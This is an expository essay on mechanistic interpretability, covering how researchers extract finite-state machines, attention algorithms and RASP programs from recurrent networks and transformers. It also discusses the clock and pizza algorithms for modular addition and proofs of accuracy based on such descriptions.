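In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) trained a network on a much smaller language, which the psychologist Arthur Reber had used to study how people learn artificial grammars. The finite-state machine for this language has six states.

| State | Permitted letters and the states they lead to |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T → 1, P → 2 |
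| 1 | S → 1, X → 3 |
| 2 | T → 2, V → 4 |
| 3 | X → 2, S → 5 |
| 4 | P → 3, V → 5 |
| 5 (end) | none |

The network had to predict the next letter of a string. The current letter isn't enough for this. TX and TXX both end in X, but X or S can follow TX, while T or V can follow TXX. The network was recurrent, so its hidden units received the current letter and a copy of their own activations from the previous step. Those activations were its only memory, and the first experiment used just three hidden units.

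After training on 60,000 random grammatical strings, the network accepted all 20,000 new grammatical strings in a test. Of 130,000 strings of random letters, it accepted only the 260 that were grammatical. It also predicted the right letters throughout several strings of about a hundred letters, although the training strings had at most 30.

To see how the network did this, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues recorded the hidden activations after each letter and grouped similar patterns together. The groups corresponded to the states of the machine. The basic method for extracting a machine from a network is to treat each such group as a state and record which group follows which when the network reads a given letter.

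Within each group, the patterns still differed slightly depending on the preceding letters. For example, T, TS and TSS all put the machine in state 1 but produced three slightly different patterns in the network. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues therefore wrote that the network's machine can be said to "approximate the idealization of a finite state automaton". This is more cautious than necessary, because small differences within a group don't matter as long as they never lead to different groups later. The tests suggest that they didn't, but no finite number of tests can prove this for every string.

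With 15 hidden units, the patterns corresponded less closely to the states. Only states 4 and 5 had a single group of patterns each, while those for states 1, 2 and 3 were split up by the letter that had led there. The network could still serve as a perfect recogniser, but it had redundant states, which the training didn't penalise. With three units, redundancy was hardly possible, but some networks developed almost the same pattern for states 1 and 3, since X or S can follow both, and then couldn't distinguish the first X in a string from the second.

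Another network learned from only 21 strings, none longer than eight letters, and its states also came to reflect the length limit. After TSSXXV it predicted V or P. After TSSSXXV, which is one S longer, it predicted only V, because a string that continued with P would have had nine letters. A finite-state machine would need many extra, unrelated states to do the same. In the network, the patterns for the two strings can be similar and still differ enough to change the prediction. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues therefore called such networks *graded* state machines.

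### What the observer contributes

Grouping a network's activation patterns into states always produces a machine of some kind, even if the network doesn't work like one. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen raised two objections to this method. The first is that patterns that are close together now may lead to different outputs later. In the theory of such machines, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input.

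One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops the whole-number part. It outputs A if the number is in the lowest third of the range, B if it is in the middle third and C if it is in the highest. Starting from 0.2, the system goes through 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 before returning to 0.2, and its first eight outputs are ABCBABCB. Starting from 0.201, the first seven outputs are the same, but by the eighth the difference has grown from 0.001 to 0.128, and the output is C instead of B. Starting the numbers closer together only delays the divergence. However finely we divide the range, some group will contain numbers that lead to different outputs later, so the extracted machine's next state will seem random although the system is deterministic. Kolen found the same behaviour in a small recurrent network. A thousand starting points within 0.01 of a common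 centre first gave different outputs at the seventh step, and after 50 steps they had spread over all the states the network could reach.

The second objection is that the way an observer measures a system can determine what kind of machine it appears to be. Suppose we check a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel at regular intervals and write *r* if it is on the right and *l* if it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of *r*'s and then a run of *l*'s of almost the same length. If we collect turns from wheels of many different speeds, we get a context-free language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because comparing two runs of any length requires unlimited counting. If we divide the circle into three regions instead of two, each turn gives three runs of almost equal length, and the same wheels produce a language in a still higher class. Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias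 decides that a continuous system is equivalent to a finite-state machine.

The wheel is a weaker example than it looks. Each wheel produces at most three kinds of turn, so no single wheel shows unlimited counting, and the complexity comes from pooling wheels of all speeds. The wheel also has no input and no task, whereas a network trained on Reber's grammar has to give particular answers to particular strings, which limits how we can divide up its states. The first objection doesn't depend on pooling and applies to any network whose small internal differences grow until they affect the answers.

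Some researchers responded by changing the networks. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, treated the network's state as a discrete state plus noise, and grouped the states during training instead of afterward. Others improved the extraction. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, obtained faithful automata from recurrent networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of simple regular languages.

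An experiment on transformers shows that Kolen's worry about the observer is still relevant. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, grouped their activations into four clusters, and compared the transitions between clusters with the true ones. A score of 0 is a perfect match. When the visible symbols made the hidden states easy to infer, the trained networks scored 0.114, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.120, and shuffled labels scored 0.379. Because the untrained networks did almost as well as the trained ones, the match is no evidence that training had created the machine. The visible symbols alone weren't enough to produce the match, since clusters made directly from the last four symbols scored 1.032, far worse than shuffled labels. When the states were harder to infer, trained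 networks scored better than untrained ones (0.221 against 0.271), and when they were very hard to infer, the clusters were about as bad as shuffled labels.

### Regions that survive noise

Kolen's own definition of a state leads to a better way of dividing up a network, which is to group activation patterns that lead to the same future behaviour rather than patterns that are close together. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its states to mimic those of the smallest machine for that computation. The online text *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains that this result concerns robust computation, and that the network must have a separate region of activation patterns for each of the machine's states. The regions can't overlap, and each must have some width in every direction. If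 a letter takes the machine from state *q* to state *r*, it must take every pattern in the region for *q* to a pattern in the region for *r*.

A single unit that stores one binary digit shows why the width of the activation ranges matters. Suppose its next activation is tanh(2*x*), where *x* is its present activation and tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Let activations of 0.8 or more stand for 1 and those of −0.8 or less for 0, and suppose that noise shifts the activation by up to 0.1 at every step. Since tanh(1.6) is about 0.92, a unit that starts at 0.8 or higher is at 0.92 or higher before the noise and at 0.82 or higher after it. The unit therefore restores its digit at every step, as a logic gate does, and can store the 1 indefinitely. A unit whose next activation was *x* would keep its digit without noise, but ten shifts of −0.1 would take it from 0.8 to −0.2.

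Casey's theorem largely answers Kolen's second objection for such networks. Once we have decided how to read the inputs and outputs, the network's behaviour determines the regions, not the observer. But the theorem only applies if the network performs the computation robustly. We can't infer that from tidy clusters, because they come from a sample of strings and the theorem is about all strings.

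Casey also argued that a network with noise in its states can perform only finite-state computations. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen pointed out that the first proof wrongly assumed that only finitely many separate regions of nonzero width can fit into a bounded space. Infinitely many can fit between 0 and 1, such as the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. The conclusion was still right, because noise of a fixed size prevents the useful regions from shrinking indefinitely, and only finitely many regions above a given size can fit. Casey published a corrected proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998).

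Maass and Orponen proved, for a much wider range of cases, that a recurrent network with any reasonable kind of noise in its activations, however small, can recognise only regular languages. Their result covers even networks that are right only slightly more often than chance. Without noise, a network could do more, because one real number can store any amount of information. For example, it could store open brackets as the digits of a decimal fraction, with 1 for ( and 2 for [, and insert each new bracket as the first digit. The fraction 0.2112 would then stand for four open brackets, and there would always be room for another. But noise of 0.001 makes the later digits unreadable, so the network can no longer keep track of deeply nested brackets.

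### When "exact" makes sense

Maass and Orponen also proved that for every regular language, some network can recognize the language without error as long as the noise stays within a fixed bound. Such a network implements a finite-state machine exactly on strings of any length, even though noise keeps changing its activations.

Normally distributed noise has no such bound. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network with this kind of noise can't even recognise the strings that begin with 0. The noise gives every state some chance of jumping to a random position unrelated to where it was before. If the chance is 1 per cent, each step erases 1 per cent of whatever difference the first symbol still makes, and after 500 steps less than 1 per cent of the original difference is left. The network can still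 recognise the strings that end with 0, and in general, apart from a finite list of additional strings, it can recognise only those sets of strings that are defined by their last few symbols.

The theorem is about strings of unlimited length. If the chance of such a jump is one in 10²⁰ per step, the network will reliably store the first symbol for longer than anyone will run it. A calculator chip has the same weakness, and people still consider it to have memory. With normally distributed noise, then, a network can't exactly implement a machine for strings of any length, but it may match the machine on all strings up to a certain length with a probability as close to 1 as we like.

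On a digital computer, each of a network's activations takes one of finitely many values, and rounding is deterministic. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) shows how to convert any transformer of this kind into an automaton that matches it bit for bit. The network therefore always implements some discrete machine exactly, but that machine rarely helps us understand the network. If a transformer has 32 activations at each position in a text and stores each in 32 bits, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) possible patterns per position. The automaton keeps all of them distinct and only repeats the network's arithmetic in another form. Researchers want a description with far fewer states, or a short procedure, and such a description may not match the network exactly.

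### Matching brackets with attention

A machine that matches 20 types of bracket nested up to ten levels deep has 11 trillion states, far too many for a small network to learn one by one. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) notes the same problem for a related class of grammars, whose machines grow exponentially with depth. It shows that a transformer can avoid this problem by processing the levels one after another in its layers.

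Transformers can do this because attention lets them look back at the whole string so far, rather than only the latest hidden state. At each position, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, at every position up to that point. This gives each of those positions a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The network then uses the weights to average the information at those positions.

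Researchers have written a simple two-layer attention algorithm for matching brackets. The first layer counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1 to find the depth at every position. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as the current position, which is the one to close next. In ( [ ], the depths are 1, 2 and 1. The most recent opening bracket with depth 1 is the round one, so the next closing bracket has to be round.

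In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The networks had one set of attention weights per layer and 32 activations at each position. They had to predict closing brackets whose partners were at least ten positions back. The networks learned a method that resembled the written algorithm. The first layer attended broadly, and the second attended mostly to the most recent open bracket. However, the first layer also recorded positions and bracket types, which the algorithm doesn't need there.

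The researchers then did what people who interpret networks often do, and replaced part of the network with something simpler. A simplified proxy of this kind can be run as a network in its own right, so one can check how well it matches the original. They simplified the second attention layer in three ways:

- They projected the queries and keys onto a few directions, using the ones that accounted for most of the variation in 1,000 training strings.
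- They sorted the queries and keys from the same strings into clusters, and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. This is a descendant of the method for extracting finite-state machines.
- They made attention all-or-nothing, so that the position with the highest score got all the weight. This simplification doesn't depend on any data.

The researchers tested the networks and proxies on four sets of 20,000 strings. Strings in the first set had the same order of opening and closing brackets, or structure, as strings seen in training, but with different types of bracket. The second and third sets contained short and long strings with new structures. Strings in the last set came from a language with brackets nested up to 20 levels deep, deeper than in training. For each set, they measured how far the proxy's attention weights differed from the network's, and how often the two made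 the same prediction.

| Test strings | Network | Proxy with four directions | Proxy with all-or-nothing attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | always right | nearly always agrees with the network | agrees closely |
| New structures | almost always right | agrees much less often | agrees closely |
| Greater depth | right about 75 per cent of the time | agrees less often | slightly more accurate than the network |

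### When the description fails and the network doesn't

On familiar structures, the second layer seems to need only four of the 32 directions, so a researcher who tested only such strings would wrongly conclude that the other 28 are irrelevant. The network also gets almost all strings with new structures right, but the proxy fails on them and so wrongly predicts that the network will fail too.

The proxies' errors help explain this. When a proxy attended to the wrong bracket, it was usually an even number of positions away from the right one. One of the directions that vary most in the training data records whether the depth is odd or even. This is often enough to find the right bracket in short, familiar strings, where few other brackets could be confused with it, but it can't distinguish depth 3 from depth 5. The network distinguishes such depths by finer differences, which account for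 too little of the variation to be included in the proxy. A proxy with eight directions still did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the network often handled correctly. The deeper levels may need directions that hardly vary in shallower strings.

The all-or-nothing proxy errs the other way by making the network look better at deep nesting than it is. At greater depths, the network often gives the right bracket the highest score but spreads too much weight over the others. Suppose the right bracket has ten rivals with equal scores. Softmax gives it 67 per cent of the weight if its score is 3 points higher than theirs, but only 21 per cent if the lead is 1 point. In the second case, the average that the network passes on is mostly information about the wrong brackets. With all-or-nothing attention, the right bracket gets all the weight in both cases.

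A proxy can therefore miss an ability that the network has, or credit the network with one it lacks. Accuracy alone would not reveal the second mistake, because the proxy gives more right answers than the network does. A test has to compare the proxy's answers with the network's rather than with the correct ones. In about a quarter of the deep cases, the network departs from the bracket-matching algorithm and so fails the task. A good description of the network would fail in the same cases.

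The proxy with four directions breaks down on new structures, but a statement that people might base on it, "The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the same depth", still describes the network well there. The statement covers only which bracket the layer finds, while the proxy is a specific claim about which numbers the layer uses to find it. A researcher could therefore draw the right conclusion from an inadequate proxy, but could not know this without testing the network itself on new structures.

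The all-or-nothing proxy is closer to the symbolic algorithm, which picks exactly one bracket. Softmax approaches this proxy as the differences between scores grow without limit, so the proxy resembles the ideal cases in Smolensky's account. At the depths used in training, the network is close enough to that limit that the difference does not matter. At greater depths, the proxy describes what the network would do if its attention were sharper.

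Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger transformers that predicted the next character in computer code. The networks were trained on Java, and their proxies agreed with them less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier, which require precise attention to one place, than for spaces and keywords. In the worst case, simplifying a single attention component reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and 61 per cent in other languages. But there was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code often indicates which bracket comes next. One of two tests with a language of simple commands also showed no clear gap, so unfamiliar inputs don't always reveal where a proxy differs from its network.

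These networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that including deeper strings in the data used to find the clusters and directions might reduce some of the gaps, but researchers would need to know in advance which unfamiliar inputs matter. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied stand-ins for parts of language models and found that even replacing words with synonyms can change most of the features an interpretation relies on, though the models' own predictions sometimes change too.

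### Extracting programs instead of machines

A program can describe strings of any length in a few lines, so it is a more natural description of a transformer than a table of states. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They first translate the whole network into a program. This translation is exact if a rescaling step in the network can be replaced by a fixed linear one, but the program can be very long. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. They then remove every part that has little effect on the answers and, where possible, replace what is left with standard operations. This reduces the program for the most frequent character to three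 lines.

One of their programs describes a network for a language with a single type of bracket and a maximum depth of four. Attention yields averages rather than counts, so the program computes what share of the string so far consists of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start of the string. It allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four times the marker's share. The marker occurs once, so the network can use its share to convert averages into counts, and the condition is equivalent to a depth below four. A finite-state machine with one state for each depth would give the same answers, but the program also describes how the network obtains the depth.

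Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Networks generalised to the longer strings in eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages. The researchers could extract programs from these networks in all eight tasks and nine of the languages, but never from networks that failed on longer strings. They take this as evidence that the networks that generalised run short programs internally and that the others rely on something more complicated. In the other five languages, the networks may still run short programs that the method can't find. In one bracket language, for example, extraction failed because the rescaling step couldn't be made linear.

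Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program and the network agree on at least 90 per cent of random strings. Agreement on a string means agreement at every position the network was trained to predict, but the program can still disagree with the network on one string in ten. If those strings were the most deeply nested ones, the program would be a domain-limited match and the score would not show it. Huang and colleagues also used strings of up to 150 symbols to simplify the programs, so although the longer strings were new to the networks, the extraction procedure had already used strings of those lengths. Testing a program as Friedman and colleagues tested their proxies would require extracting it from short strings only and then comparing it with the network on longer ones.

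## Networks that learn clock arithmetic

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 10 + 5 is 3. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Researchers can therefore test a network on every possible input, which they can't do for bracket matching because strings of brackets can have any length. Small networks learn modular addition perfectly, and researchers have studied how they work in unusual detail, but they still disagree about which algorithm the networks carry out.

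### Memorising first, adding later

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113. The network soon answered all of these correctly but got most of the others wrong. Further training on the same sums seemed to have no effect until, after about 10,000 passes through them, accuracy on the other 70 per cent rose rapidly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

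After working out how the finished network adds, Nanda and colleagues looked for the same procedure in earlier versions of it. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised answers. The general procedure formed over the next 8,000. During that time, deleting it did more and more damage to the answers on the training sums, but the intact network still did as badly as before on other sums. Its answers to those improved only in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, when training removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights during training, because the general procedure needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

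Just before pass 9,400, then, the network contained most of a working procedure for addition but still got new sums wrong, because its output combined the procedure's result with the effects of memorisation. Finding an algorithm inside a network therefore doesn't show that the algorithm determines what the network does.

### Adding angles

The procedure treats numbers as angles, and later researchers named it the clock algorithm. On an ordinary clock face, each hour is a twelfth of a turn, and one can add 10 and 5 by adding their angles. On the simplest clock for a modulus *p*, adding 1 moves the hand 1/*p* of a turn. The network uses several clocks at once. On a clock with frequency *k*, adding 1 moves the hand *k*/*p* of a turn, so the number *a* has the angle 2π*ka*/*p*.

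The network stores this angle as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a circle, which are its cosine and sine. To add two angles *x* and *y*, it uses two identities from trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The last layer then gives every possible answer *c* a score,

score(*c*) = Σ α*ₖ* cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

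where the sum runs over the frequencies and α*ₖ* is the weight of each. If *c* is the right answer, every cosine is 1, its maximum. Otherwise the cosines are smaller and some are negative. The network's answer is the number with the highest score. It never has to check whether a total exceeds 112, because 120 and 7 have the same angle on every clock.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely relies on five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its internal values match those of the clock algorithm only approximately. At frequency 14, for instance, the cosine identity requires the two products to have equal and opposite weights, but the network's weights are 44.6 and −43.6. The formula for the scores accounts for 95 per cent of their variation.

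Nanda and colleagues then deleted parts of the network's computation and measured the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For each sum, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else from the scores lowered it by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (4.73). The network's deviations from the algorithm thus seem mostly to hurt its performance, unlike the small differences between depths that the bracket-matching networks relied on.

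### Room for error

The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the next highest score, and the amount of error the internal values can have before an answer changes depends on it. With frequency 1 alone and a weight of 1, the two numbers next to the right answer have the next highest score, and the margin is 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. Frequency 10 alone gives the same margin, but the next highest score belongs to the numbers 34 away from the right answer. On that clock, 34 steps make 340/113 turns, which is 1/113 of a turn more than three full turns, so those numbers are as close to the right answer as its neighbours are at frequency 1.

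A wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one clock is usually far from it on the other. With both frequencies, a number next to the correct answer scores about 0.152 lower than it (0.0015 + 0.1506), and a number 34 away scores about 1.32 lower.

| Frequencies, each with weight 1 | Margin | Distance of the closest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 34 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.152 | 1 |
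| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 2.41 | 16 |

The right answer gets the highest score as long as errors shift each score by less than half the margin. That allows errors of less than 0.0008 with frequency 1 alone, about 0.076 with two frequencies and about 1.2 with the five the network learned. Choosing the highest score then removes the errors completely, much as a logic gate removes small errors in a voltage.

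The loss is too low for them to have changed any answer. If the network got a sum wrong, it would give the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that sum would be at least 0.69. Averaged over all 12,769 sums, one such mistake would make the loss at least 0.00005. The measured loss was 0.00000024, more than 200 times smaller.

### Is it exact?

The network computes modular addition correctly on every possible input. People would probably add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is too large, which treats 118 and 5 as different totals until the subtraction. The network uses a different procedure, in which 118 and 5 are the same point on the clocks.

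The network implements the clock algorithm only approximately if its cosines must match the algorithm's. The implementation is exact if we instead treat each total from 0 to 112 as a symbol, represented by a region of hidden states in the way that a range of voltages represents a digit. Every sum then puts the network in the right region, and copying the entire hidden state from one sum to another gives the second sum the first one's answer, as the algorithm predicts.

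The clock algorithm also has a separate variable for the angle on each clock, and an intervention can change one without changing the others. Suppose an intervention on an ideal clock network with frequencies 1 and 10 sets the first angle to its value for a total of 0 and the second to its value for a total of 96, a combination that no sum produces. The highest score is then 1.931, for the answer 107, and the next is 1.920, for the answer 6. The margin between them is 0.011, down from 0.152 for ordinary sums. A real network with errors of 0.01 in its scores would still get every ordinary sum right, but under this intervention it could produce 6 where the algorithm gives 107.

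Five frequencies give about 18 billion combinations of angles, but only 113 of them occur in a sum. The implementation can reasonably be called exact for those 113 and approximate for the rest. Although the rest are irrelevant to anyone who only wants sums from the network, they matter for the claim that it handles the five angles separately, because that claim is about what would happen if one angle changed alone.

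The network also rounds only once, when it chooses the answer, so errors could accumulate if a similar network had to add a long list of numbers first.

### The same answers from a pizza

The clock algorithm requires multiplication, since its identities contain products such as cos *x* cos *y*. Attention lets a transformer multiply, because it weights one part of the input by an amount that depends on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) also trained transformers with all the attention weights fixed at the same value. These learned addition modulo 59 perfectly too, but by a procedure that Zhong and colleagues called the pizza algorithm.

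The pizza algorithm also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that angle gives 4, the correct total. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, and doubling that gives 16, which is also 4 on the clock. The midpoints of all pairs that total 4 lie on the line through 2 and 8. The lines for the different totals cut the disc into slices like a pizza, and the network has to determine which slice contains the midpoint.

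Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplying the inputs. Absolute values are enough, and ReLU units can easily compute those. For any angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*, with an error of at most 0.17. The resulting score on one clock is

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

which is the clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If the two numbers lie opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, the midpoint is the centre itself and belongs to no slice. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but some pairs come close. With a modulus of 59, the first factor can fall below 0.03, and the margin shrinks in proportion.

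Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the two procedures apart.

- **Effect of each input.** They compared how the scores respond to small changes in the two numbers' coordinates. In the pizza algorithm only the sum of the coordinates matters, so the responses should be identical. The similarity was 0.99 in a network with fixed attention and 0.33 in one with ordinary attention.
- **Effect of distance.** On a scale where 0 means that the right answer's score depends only on the difference between the two numbers, and 1 means that the difference is irrelevant, the two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.
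- **One circle at a time.** Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention, and it still got 32.8 per cent of the sums right. It failed completely at certain differences between the numbers, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the remaining scores and the clock formula for 75 per cent.

With three circles, the same network got 91.4 per cent of the sums right. Adding three more circles, on which numbers that had been opposite each other are neighbours, raised this to 100 per cent. The complete network adds correctly by running several unreliable copies of a procedure in parallel, which fail on different pairs of numbers. For a single copy, addition is a domain-limited match.

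Zhong and colleagues could shift networks of the same width between the clock and pizza algorithms by varying how much of the ordinary attention they kept. The transition was fairly sharp, and they thought some networks near the transition might use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained.

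### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the two procedures are more similar than they look. They compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one replace a sum with a large modulus by several sums with small ones. For example, to find a total modulo 91, one can find it modulo 7 and modulo 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the total is 10 modulo 91.

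A prime number such as 113 can't be split up like this, but frequencies can serve a similar purpose. On the clock with frequency 10, the numbers 0, 34 and 79 lie side by side, so a hidden unit tuned to that frequency responds to all of them and to others nearby. Each frequency narrows the answer to such a group, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups. McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies have at least a 90 per cent chance of giving a margin above 0.6 for a modulus of 113, and 13 are enough for a modulus of about a million. The number of frequencies grew just as slowly in the networks they trained, some with ordinary and some with fixed attention.

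McCracken and colleagues regard the clock and the pizza as two implementations of this more abstract algorithm, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order while storing their data differently. This is plausible, but the abstract description predicts less. It doesn't imply that networks should have difficulty with pairs of opposite numbers, which is how Zhong and colleagues recognised the pizza algorithm.

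Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. They examined the values that enter the hidden units in hundreds of trained networks, and in a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both published networks, the pairs of numbers formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, and the hidden units responded most strongly when the two numbers were equal.

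This need not contradict the earlier measurements by Zhong and colleagues, which were of the final scores. A hidden layer can depend on the difference between the numbers even when the scores barely do. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this in networks with fixed attention, whose scores were closer to the clock formula than the pizza algorithm predicts. These networks also use frequencies twice as high as the main ones. Numbers half a turn apart on one clock are a full turn apart on a clock with twice the frequency, so they coincide there, and the second clock makes up for the weakness of the first. On this account, the hidden layer still contains the cosines that Nanda and colleagues found, but the network may not have computed them by multiplying.

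Researchers can also miss an algorithm by describing a network in unsuitable variables. Networks that learn modular multiplication seem to use nearly all frequencies, with no obvious pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern appears when we replace each number by its logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to get it. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying numbers becomes adding their logarithms, and the network turns out to be another clock. This relabelling is much more informative than a mapping that works like a lookup table, because it applies to all inputs alike and exposes a few simple frequencies.

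### Proofs from descriptions

A good description of a network should let us prove something about the network without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copy whatever they attend to. Their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent.

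Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network. It uses the description for the parts of the network that the description covers, and assumes that the rest takes whatever values would lower accuracy the most.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description; runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into separate pathways | 34 million | 95.3% |
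| Also how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of the remainder | 2 million | 34.9% |

A shorter proof gives a weaker guarantee for the same network because it can't rule out that small errors combine in the worst way. Suppose one part of the network lowers the right answer's score by 5 only when the last number is 0, and another part lowers it by 5 only when the last number is 1. The two never happen together, so the true worst case is a drop of 5, but a proof that examines the parts separately can only guarantee that the drop is at most 10. Gross and colleagues recovered some of the lost guarantee by separating out what such errors have in common. But when they simplified three successive matrices separately, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there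 is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't combine in the worst way.

Removing the remainder from the modular-addition network improved its scores, but it is harder to prove the remainder harmless without running all the sums. A low guarantee may therefore mean that the description is wrong, or that it is right but doesn't explain why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues found that, within one type of proof, networks that fitted their description better had higher guarantees, so a guarantee is some evidence of how good a description is. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to a family of tasks that includes modular addition. A program takes a network and a proposed description, checks whether the weights fit the description, builds an idealised network from it, and calculates a guaranteed accuracy.

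Yip and colleagues wanted such a proof for the least understood step of the pizza algorithm, the doubling of the angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the hidden layer doubles angles by trying all the inputs. Yip and colleagues explained how it does so. If we write *s* for the angle of the midpoint and γ for the angle of a possible answer, then

∫ ReLU(cos(*s* + φ)) cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2*s* − γ),

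where φ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side contains the doubled angle. Each hidden unit has its own value of φ and supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, and the layer adds up the rectangles. In the network they examined most closely, the values for one frequency were about 0.05 radians apart, so the circle had more than a hundred rectangles.

The result only approximates the integral because the rectangles are finite in number and uneven in width. Yip and colleagues were able to bound the error from the weights, in time that grows with the size of the layer rather than the number of possible sums. They count a bound as informative if it shows that the error is smaller than the integral. An informative bound supports their account of the layer, but it doesn't prove that any particular sum comes out right unless the error is also small compared with the margin.

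The integral is a limit of the kind Smolensky had in mind, in this case the limit of infinitely many hidden units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that an idealised network whose hidden units have random angles gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of units grows. A trained network only needs enough units for the margin to exceed the errors.

One can also limit the remainder in advance. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) start with weights that exactly implement a known algorithm for recognising textures, then train the network while keeping the weights close to their starting values. The paper reports that the trained network "roughly retains" its original interpretation. But the distance between two sets of weights doesn't measure how well the algorithm still fits. A change too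 small to matter in a clock network with five frequencies could ruin one with only frequency 1.

### Do steps need parts?

Most accounts of implementation require each step of an algorithm to have a counterpart among the network's parts. In these networks, the counterparts are spread across many units. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, 44 hidden units work mainly at frequency 14, and the cosine of the total is a weighted sum over the hidden layer. In a pizza network, each unit adds a rectangle, and the doubled angle appears only in the sum. The requirement is still a real constraint if groups of units and directions count as parts, because researchers can remove or replace these parts and check whether the answers change as predicted.

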